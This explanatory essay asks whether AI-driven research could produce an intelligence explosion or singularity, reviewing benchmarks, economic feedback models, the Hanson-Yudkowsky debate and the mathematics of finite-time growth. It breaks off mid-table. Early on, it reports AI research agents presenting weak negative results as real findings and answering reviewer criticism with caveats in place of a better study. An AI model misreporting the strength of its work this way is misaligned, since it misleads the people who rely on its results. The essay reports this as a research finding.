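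The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

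Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents send their drafts for AI review. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study, which suggests that noticing problems was not the main difficulty.

The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures.

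### How all of these results can be true

| Test | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments that raise a known score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Epoch AI | Invent a method as good as an unseen human one | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Decide what evidence would answer a question, then find it | Both papers rejected |

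AI does best when it can see after each experiment whether the score has gone up. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0 went from slightly more efficient than the best expert to about half as efficient, though the expert had been able to see the scores. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the difference between the tests.

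The models also differ in age. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, was only 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert on TasteVal, so Opus 5.5 might write better papers. But the newer models failed to finish Epoch AI's task, which suggests that age is not the whole explanation.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented methods in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions. Both groups mostly combined or adapted known techniques. TasteVal therefore shows that AI can beat experts at this common kind of research, but it doesn't show that AI can replace them at inventing new methods, which is the rarest kind.

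Favaro and Clark argue that most progress comes from incremental work. Fundamental ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If this is right, AI could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything fundamental.

The usual reply is that such improvements will run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches speeds up the harvest at first, but once those branches are bare, people have to pick the rest at their old speed.

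*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, even perfect optimization can only double its speed. Progress then depends on parts of the system where AI helps less, such as its basic design.

Newer models do seem to find harder improvements. When Prime Intellect had agents without internet access try to train a small language model in fewer steps, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though all the winning techniques resembled published ones. Whether the loop continues may depend on whether AI learns to make new discoveries before it uses up the improvements that known techniques allow.

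### Has overall progress bent upward?

If AI were greatly accelerating AI research, better models should eventually arrive faster. But in a note on measuring how well AI optimizes programs, METR (2026) points out that faster research shows up in this way only after a company has built the resulting model.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without step-by-step reasoning had gained only six points a year. Progress therefore sped up when the first reasoning models appeared. Claude was then writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so automated research probably doesn't explain the change.

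The scores up to early August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, show no clear second bend. The top score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods.

The rate looks different between other dates. From October 2025 to April 2026, the top score rose by 21 points a year, but over the next three months it rose by less than one point. Most of these scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so a few months of fast or slow progress prove little.

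Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up more clearly, with its doubling time roughly halving. Favaro and Clark rely on this trend when they say AI progress is accelerating. METR tests mainly software and similar work, so the two measures may differ because progress has sped up more in those fields than elsewhere.

Returns to ability can also accelerate while scores on Epoch AI's index rise in a straight line. Jaffe and Sherburn found that before December 2025, a model had to gain 15.7 points on the index to become twice as efficient at choosing experiments. Since then, 4.6 points have been enough. Each point used to add about 4.5 percent to efficiency and now adds about 16 percent.

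This is some of the most direct evidence that equal gains in general ability have growing effects on AI research. Its two main weaknesses are that the result depends on how Epoch AI spaces the points on its scale, and that the problems in TasteVal are small and can be scored quickly and reliably. Choosing good experiments is also only part of building a better model.

### How much comes from more hardware?

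AI companies have been rapidly buying computing power, which would improve their models even if AI did no research. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives figures that can be used to estimate roughly how much of AI progress comes from hardware and how much from algorithms. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three to ten, depending on the estimate. Measured in doublings, hardware accounts for nearly 60 percent of progress using the lowest estimate for algorithms and about 40 percent using the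 highest.

Hardware's true share may be higher, because many algorithmic improvements give their full benefit only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Companies have also published little about the computing they have used for training since 2024, the period in which AI began to do much of their research.

The same problem affects OpenAI's report that each researcher ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. The company notes that it also had much more computing power. We can't tell how many of the extra experiments were due to AI without knowing how many researchers could have run with the old tools on the new hardware.

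### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a test of whether AI research is speeding up. Gaining one point on Epoch AI's index takes roughly a 15 percent improvement in algorithms. If research has proportionate returns (an r of 1), that point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, or the next point will take longer unless the company adds people or hardware.

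The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they estimated, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 percent, or by about 4 percent if the true gain is only twofold.

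Even the fourfold figure measures only staff output. Research also needs computing power, so the overall effect on research should be smaller.

On these numbers, AI progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and hardware, but the margin is too small to be sure. The threshold depends on r and would fall to about 8 percent if r were 1.9, one of the higher estimates for language models.

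The 9 percent is also an average over the whole period. If each of the first 12 points had added 6 percent and each of the last four 19 percent, staff would still have become four times as productive, but the loop would already have passed the threshold. The paper says there is ample evidence that the effect of each point has been rising, though nobody has measured how quickly. METR, where two of the authors work, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

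### Which figures would settle it?

In a note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR says the most uncertain link is how much more capable models speed up the improvement of algorithms. It welcomes what companies have disclosed but says they could release much more, and refers to a wish list in the paper. The most useful items are these:

| Missing figure | What it would help to show |
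|---|---|
| Computing used to train each new model | How much progress comes from better algorithms instead of more hardware |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | How fast total research effort is growing |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, listed separately | Which kinds of human work still limit progress |
| Share of technical advances made by AI | Whether AI contributes ideas that end up in new models |
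| AI's results on real training problems, working alone | Whether success on benchmarks carries over to actual research |

Companies have published almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

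Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. Their answers would help show how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

The paper also proposes a randomized trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare how much each team improved the company's algorithms. It could then repeat the trial with every new model. If each point on Epoch AI's index added more to the teams' progress than the last, the loop would be getting stronger, even if the company's total output was also rising because it had bought more chips.

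## Would acceleration in one field spread to the others?

Accelerating AI research would transform the AI industry, but it wouldn't be a break with earlier history if hospitals, farms and courts still worked much as they do now. Even a singularity in the looser sense requires the gains to reach most fields, which could happen in three main ways.

The quickest way for acceleration to spread is through one system that is good at many things. If a company finds a better way to train its model to write code, and the model also gets better at chemistry, chemists benefit as soon as they can use it, without anyone having to discover anything about chemistry first.

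Gains can also spread through tools. A model that has not improved at chemistry could still write a faster simulation program, which chemists could use to test more molecules. How much this speeds up their work depends on how much of it was simulation.

Finally, AI that raises output leaves more money for research of every kind, including research that AI can't help with directly. This is already happening at AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, although investors still fund most of their spending. The effect on the wider economy is much weaker so far. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over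 the next three years. If research kept its share of spending, research funding would also rise by only 0.8 percent.

### One deep insight or thousands of small ones?

A sudden singularity would depend mostly on the same system being good at many things, because new tools and bigger budgets take time to have an effect. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about how far ability in one field carries over to others.

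Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in secret until its costs are low enough, then suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and it used its own tools to make better ones. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build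 and use them.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak in what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Someone who designs a computer mouse still has the same brain afterward, but an AI that found a better way of thinking could immediately use it to look for the next improvement and to do almost any other task. Similarly, human brains can do algebra and build rockets, though they evolved for neither.

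Yudkowsky would not have invested in an ordinary UberTool either. He said a project with such ambitions had to be an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought including farming set the standard too low.

Hanson doubts that thinking is a single skill. In an interview with AI Impacts, he said that ability consists largely of doing many small things robustly in complicated environments. If a job draws on 1,000 separate skills and a new idea doubles an AI's ability at ten of them, the other 990 stay the same. But if all 1,000 rely on the same underlying process, improving that process could help with the whole job.

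Hanson later argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* that a sudden takeoff would require an AI to find a way to improve itself that was far faster than any earlier method, worked across a very wide range of tasks, and kept working over many orders of magnitude. In *AI Risk Again*, he argued that individual ventures and innovations have always been small compared with the world economy.

### What later AI systems suggest

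The breadth of today's models favors Yudkowsky. OpenAI's general-purpose models can design proteins, prove theorems and write programs, tasks that once required separate software. In 2008, Hanson thought AI learned slowly mainly because it lacked knowledge, so he was enthusiastic about Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Language models did need a great deal of knowledge, but they acquired it through one general method of learning from text.

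The way companies built these models looks more like Hanson's account. They relied on text by millions of people, chips from a worldwide supply chain, and a long series of improvements, many of which spread between companies. No small team produced the models with a single insight into thinking. Even the recent AI systems that chose experiments better than experts did mostly combined or adapted known techniques. The models' abilities are also uneven, as METR found when it compared time horizons across fields.

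*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, warns that it is easy to choose examples that favor either one and says that a fair assessment also needs a baseline for comparison. Their most important disagreement is still open. People designed the general training methods behind today's models, so the models' breadth doesn't show that an AI's improvements to itself would help with most other tasks.

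Hanson could also be right about the source of progress without ruling out a singularity. He doubts that one small project would overtake everyone else, but he has described a future in which the world economy doubles every week to every month. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how organizations might together sustain a feedback loop that none could sustain alone. Suppose each improvement at a company leads to 0.6 further improvements of the same size there, and to another 0.6 at companies that learn of it. If every company kept its discoveries secret, progress at each would die away. With sharing, each improvement leads to 1.2 more, and the whole industry speeds up.

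Sharing also affects who gains. Hanson noted that competitors stay more evenly matched when information leaks, when they use common standards, and when they depend on one another's products. He thought leaks were the main reason that gains were less lopsided in the transitions to farming and industry than in earlier ones. Yudkowsky agreed that these things matter, but he expected recursivity and the advantage of an early lead to matter most for AI.

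### Acceleration only where answers can be checked

Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for code and proofs, which a program can check. It is much harder to use for a company's strategy, because a strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun those years with a different one.

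AI research has many problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, such as making a training program run faster. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI, using each improvement to find the next, without becoming much better at work that has no automatic check. Ord thinks even unlimited computing power might not close this gap. He adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some fields lack training data, because much of what their workers know depends on context or is hard to put into words. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than yesterday without being able to say why, so a model may have no text to learn this from.

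One reason METR gives that an acceleration might fizzle out is that AI's abilities could be specific to research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this by separating the ability to improve algorithms from the broad ability that raises economic output, and including only the first in the feedback loop. In this model, whether algorithmic progress keeps accelerating doesn't depend on broad ability, so an acceleration inside AI companies would not have to show up anywhere else.

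Broad ability accelerates only if enough of each gain in algorithms carries over to it. The table below uses made-up numbers to show a case where less carries over each time.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Months taken | Gain in broad ability | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 20% | 1.7% |
| Second | 8.5 | 10% | 1.2% |
| Third | 6 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

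By the fourth doubling, algorithms are improving almost three times as fast as at the start, but broad ability is improving only about a third as fast as it was. A company that looked only at its algorithms would think progress was accelerating, even though its customers would see it slowing down.

According to the paper, an acceleration limited to easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Such an acceleration could bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, while less self-contained fields moved slowly. The contrast between mathematics and medicine in 2026 fits this prediction, though drug trials would be slow even if AI understood medicine perfectly.

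Some writers expect AI research itself to remove these limits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything" (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*). He allowed that robotics might take longer and that society might choose to slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

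Acceleration in one field could plausibly spread to others if an AI optimizing only for its score on a benchmark discovered how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad. Such a system could learn a hospital's routines in a few weeks, as a new employee does, instead of needing millions of recorded cases.

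Aschenbrenner's prediction is convincing for fields that lack only a better learning method. It is weaker where AI needs information that nobody has collected, because even an excellent learner would still need that information. AI research may also be harder to check than it looks. When AI agents had to decide what would count as good evidence, human reviewers rejected both of their papers. An AI that is good only at raising scores on known tests might therefore never find the new learning method that other fields need.

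### When sectors speed one another up

Davidson and colleagues model how progress spreads through tools and money. Their model economy has several sectors, such as software, computer hardware and the production of ordinary goods. New ideas get harder to find in each sector, but progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how strongly each sector affects itself and every other sector. In this simplified example with two sectors, each number is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in one technology raises the speed of progress in another.

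| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.4% | +0.7% |

If only software improved, its percentage growth rate would fall, because a 1 percent improvement raises the speed of further progress by only 0.7 percent. The same is true of chips. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each becomes 1.1 percent faster, so their percentage growth rates keep rising. For a larger network, the number corresponding to 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, which combines the strength of all the network's loops. Growth is explosive if this number is above 1.

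The gains have to come back to the sector that produced them. If better software helped chip designers but better chips did nothing for software, the eigenvalue in the example would fall from 1.1 to 0.7. Chip designers would still benefit, but progress in both sectors would eventually slow.

A field can also benefit from AI without being part of any feedback loop. Suppose medical research does nothing to improve AI, but each 1 percent improvement in software speeds up medical research by 0.4 percent. A thousandfold improvement in software would then make medical research about 16 times as fast, before accounting for medical problems getting harder. If each 1 percent improvement sped up research by only 0.1 percent, the same thousandfold improvement would double its speed. Acceleration in AI could therefore speed up every field while most still progressed far more slowly than AI.

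In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, 8 percent is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and 13 percent makes growth explosive. Hardware research matters especially because it has had much better returns in the past than research in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods.

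The simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, with AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, rests on several assumptions:

- **No task holds back the rest.** The simulation sets σ at 1, so abundant AI work can always make up for scarce human work. This is also why the 13 percent threshold is so low. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, AI that did 13 percent of all work infinitely well would raise output by only about 6 percent.
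- **Past returns to research continue.** The model uses historical estimates for software and hardware. If chips are close to their physical limits, the strongest part of the network will weaken.
- **AI is already useful elsewhere.** The 5 percent is an input to the simulation, which therefore can't show whether automating software research would cause AI to take over tasks in other sectors.

The assumption about bottlenecks is the most important. Whether AI can stay ahead of bottlenecks by taking over new tasks depends largely on how well its abilities carry over between fields, the point on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed. The six-year figure also doesn't apply to every explosive case. If the feedback loops are only just strong enough, output may take many decades to run away.

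### From software to chips to factories

An acceleration might also spread in stages through the industries that AI depends on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so the same factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

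| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print enough chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

Forethought, the research group that published these estimates, calls them very rough. It puts r for software at around 1 or slightly higher, which is why the chance is about even.

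For chip technology, past data suggest an r of about 5 when all the inputs to research increase. AI would supply only the thinking, which Forethought assumes is 60 percent of the inputs, so r falls to 3. Better chips can train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lowers it again because experts believe current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. It concludes that r is still comfortably above 1.

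The argument for acceleration in chip production requires fewer assumptions about new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1 even if nobody improves the design. Any improvement would raise r above 1, unless raw materials became so scarce that each new robot took much more work to build. Forethought expects innovation to make up for such shortages, as it usually has in the past.

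In Forethought's model, the loops' values of r add up, so together the loops can accelerate AI progress even if none of them would alone. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, the total would be 1.3, and AI progress would accelerate once AI had automated both.

Forethought estimates a 75 percent chance that at least one of the first two loops will sustain acceleration, and a 90 percent chance that at least one of all three will. If the loops were independent, these chances would be more than 80 and more than 96 percent, but Forethought notes that the loops share some possible weaknesses. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to help research very little, all three will be weaker than expected.

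The loops with the best chances of accelerating are also the hardest for AI to take over. Chip designers do more varied work than AI researchers, and experienced engineers often pass on their knowledge in person, so there is less data to train on. Their experiments are physical, so the results are hard to check automatically. Automating chip production would require an even wider range of skills and far better robots than today's. Forethought's percentages apply only after AI has automated the whole loop, so they don't include the chance that AI never becomes good enough at chip design or factory work.

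They also leave out regulation and other human decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. The software loop could continue on computers that companies already own, but every new chip factory would need land, power and permits, even if robots built it.

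## Could accelerating progress become a singularity in the strict sense?

Feedback loops that strengthen one another could accelerate progress for a long time. This doesn't guarantee a singularity in the strict sense, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date.

### The test for a finite date

Suppose that the speed of improvement depends only on the current level of ability, A, so that dA/dt = f(A). The next small gain, dA, then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, gives the date at which ability becomes infinite:

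t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity if the total is finite and f(A) stays above zero at every level, since progress that stops at any level can't reach infinity.

The table compares three rules for the speed of improvement. In each case ability starts at 10, and the constants are set so that it reaches 100 after one year.

| Ability reaches | Speed proportional to A | Speed proportional to A log A | Speed proportional to A² |
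|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year and 40 days |
| 100 million | 7 years | 3 years | 1 year and 41 days |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 years | 4 years | 1 year and 41 days |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 1 year and 41 days |

The first rule gives ordinary exponential growth. The other two are super-exponential, but only A² produces a singularity in the strict sense. Under A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit in a finite time, and ability goes from 10,000 to infinity in about ten hours. Under A log A, ability takes a year to reach the square of its current level, whatever that level is, so it would take infinitely many years to reach infinity.

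*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test to show that growth becomes infinite at a finite date if its speed rises as ability raised to any power above 1, but not if the power is 1 or less. Most economic models of self-improvement assume that speed follows a power of ability, so they imply a singularity whenever the returns ratio is above 1. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the singularity arrives after 41 months with a ratio of 2, and after about 16 years with a ratio of 1.1.

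According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kurzweil preferred another rule, A log A, because he found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Ord suggests this rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress would then be proportional to A log A. But he considers this a narrow possibility, since duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily slow growth below this rate.

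A rising growth rate is therefore not enough evidence of a singularity. If ability grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would still be finite in every later month.

### A forecast for November 13, 2026

The best-known attempt to apply a rule like A² to the real world is the population forecast that Thorstad cites as a warning. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population in their equation grew at a rate proportional to roughly its square. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

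Their formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before that date. It gives 2.7 billion for 1960, when the population was about 3 billion, and 5.4 billion for late 1993. Willms notes that at the halfway point the population was larger than the formula predicted. The forecast became less accurate from about 1993, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). For November 2025 the formula gives 179 billion, more than 20 times the real population.

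The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the equation failed because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster didn't allow for. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the forecast was published. The formula required that rate to keep rising, so the peak was the first sign that the forecast would fail. The total population stayed close to the forecast for another 30 years, so someone who compared only the totals would have noticed the problem decades late.

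Von Foerster probably didn't expect the equation to hold right up to the date it predicted. The exact day, November 13, was a joke, since it was his birthday. The calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time reported in 1960 that he didn't really believe the population would reach infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population under control.

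The forecast would have failed even if people had wanted as many children as possible. According to Shendruk, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. For the formula to hold, the doubling time had to fall to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. But the equation did not account for the nine months a pregnancy takes or the many years a baby needs to grow up and have children.

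### Progress that moves in steps

An AI company has to finish an improvement before using it to make the next one. Equations for AI progress often leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous, as if a half-finished model could already help build the rest of itself.

Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the sound gets louder in steps. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation works well, but an AI company may need months for each step.

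Suppose that ability starts at 1 and that each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Over five years, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², ability also starts at 1 but becomes infinite after one year.

No rule for the size of the steps can produce a singularity if every generation takes the same time. Only a limited number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord therefore shows that a singularity requires two things:

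1. Generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. Ability must keep growing without any upper bound.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds:

| Generation times in months | Time for infinitely many generations |
|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, … | Infinite |
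| 12, 6, 4, 3, … (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, …) | Infinite |
| 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75, … (12 divided by 1, 4, 9, 16, …) | 20 months |
| 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7, … (each 10% shorter than the last) | 10 years |

A company whose generations took 12, 10.8, 9.7 and 8.7 months would be on course for a singularity, while one whose generations took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months would not, even though it seems to be accelerating much faster. The first company's generations wouldn't become the shorter ones until about the 35th. We can't tell from a few generations of data which kind of series a company is following.

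The second condition is much easier to meet, because the gains can shrink from one generation to the next. If successive generations add 1, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total still grows without limit. If generation times also shrink fast enough, the result is a singularity. If they shrink too slowly, even extremely large gains can't make up for it.

Generation time and doubling time are easy to confuse. If every generation takes six months, but the first doubles ability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. The doubling time can keep falling towards zero without a singularity, because each generation still takes six months. The falling doubling time of METR's time horizon is therefore evidence that the horizon is growing super-exponentially, but not that a singularity is coming.

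*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If each improvement leads to 1.2 further improvements in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 44 percent a year. More research can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise the limit.

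### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which generation times do shrink fast enough. In Ord's version, people double the speed of computers in two years, and then AI researchers running on those computers take over. Each time the computers double in speed, so do the researchers, who then need half as long for the next doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, which adds up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

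After 20 doublings in this example, computers are about a million times as fast as at the start, and two minutes remain. For the pattern to continue, the researchers must then design the next generation of chips, manufacture them and start using them within one minute.

Faster thinking can shorten the design work, but making the chips also takes time. The example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, but the research needed for better chips has risen in the past. Ord adds that improving chips has also taken more and more money, and that physics limits how fast chips can become.

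The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require the speed to double each time. If the first generation takes 12 months, a singularity still occurs when the second works four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth 16 times, and so on. But there is no singularity if the second works only twice as fast as the first, the third three times, the fourth four times, and so on.

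### How short could a generation become?

Any minimum generation time, even a thousandth of a second, rules out Solomonoff's singularity. Each generation requires some computation, which takes time on any real machine. This is a strong argument against general ability becoming infinite at a finite date. It doesn't rule out an infinite value on a narrow measure, such as the average time between failures.

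How low the minimum is still matters a great deal, and it depends on what AI is improving. Ord gives examples from seconds to decades:

- An AI agent could redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds.
- A better method of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, takes months to develop and use.
- A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

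The fastest loop won't necessarily determine the overall rate of progress, because it may soon run out of improvements. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some good changes, but the model inside stays the same. If the agent runs out of changes to make, further progress would have to wait for a new model or better chips. Ord thinks such a loop is very unlikely to take off by itself.

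AI could make the slower loops much faster. For example, a more efficient training method could produce the next model sooner, and that model could find a still more efficient method. But Ord expects each loop to reach a point where some minimum amount of time has to pass before the next improvement. If each generation still raised ability by the same percentage, he would expect progress to go through four phases:

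1. Human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each generation doubles ability, and the generation time falls from a year to a minimum of a month. Ability doubles each year at first, but grows 4,096-fold a year once the generation time reaches its minimum. While the generation time is falling, the data might fit an equation with a singularity very well, and only someone who knew about the minimum could tell that the equation was about to fail.

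This sequence depends on what each generation adds. If each one added a fixed amount after the generation time reached its minimum, ability would rise in a straight line. If the percentage gains kept growing, super-exponential growth could continue until it reached a ceiling, but there would still be no singularity. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems whose answers a program can check.

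### What could put a ceiling on ability?

Several limits could stop ability from rising further, and the lowest of them would matter first:

- **The problem itself.** A perfect chess player can still lose if it starts without its queen, and even a perfect reasoner can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Some measures also have a best possible value, such as the matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, which OpenAI proved in November 2026 that no method can beat.
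- **Physics.** Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, a data center that uses a gigawatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same computers.
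- **Data.** An AI may have no way to learn a skill if nobody has recorded the necessary information.

Ord also thinks the process might stall before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. So two intelligence explosions could end at different levels, and neither would have to produce anything close to a perfect reasoner.

Some physical limits restrict the speed of improvement rather than its final level. Jafari and colleagues show how to calculate such limits from a facility's power, cooling, memory and data connections. If ability can't rise by more than a certain amount per day, it can't become infinite by any date, however strong the feedback. But power supplies grow, and better software can do more with the same power, so a limit calculated for one facility holds only while that facility and its software stay the same.

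Limits on algorithms can also rise. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, research gets harder as an approach to AI nears the best it can do, which eventually ends any self-amplifying burst of progress. A new design or training method can raise the limit and start another burst, so a slowdown might mean only that researchers have used up the improvements available with one approach.

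### Enormous growth without a singularity

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes ability will really become infinite. Modelers usually expect the equation to fail before the date when it predicts infinite ability. It can still be useful until then, much as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food. Super-exponential growth is so fast near that date that an equation accurate for only a few years could still correctly describe a thousandfold or millionfold improvement.

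Solomonoff's example shows how much growth is possible without a singularity. Suppose his doublings of computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on until they reach a minimum time, and every later doubling takes that minimum. The table shows how much faster computers would become in ten years if their speed reached no limit first.

| Minimum time for a doubling | Doublings completed in ten years | Increase in speed |
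|---|---|---|
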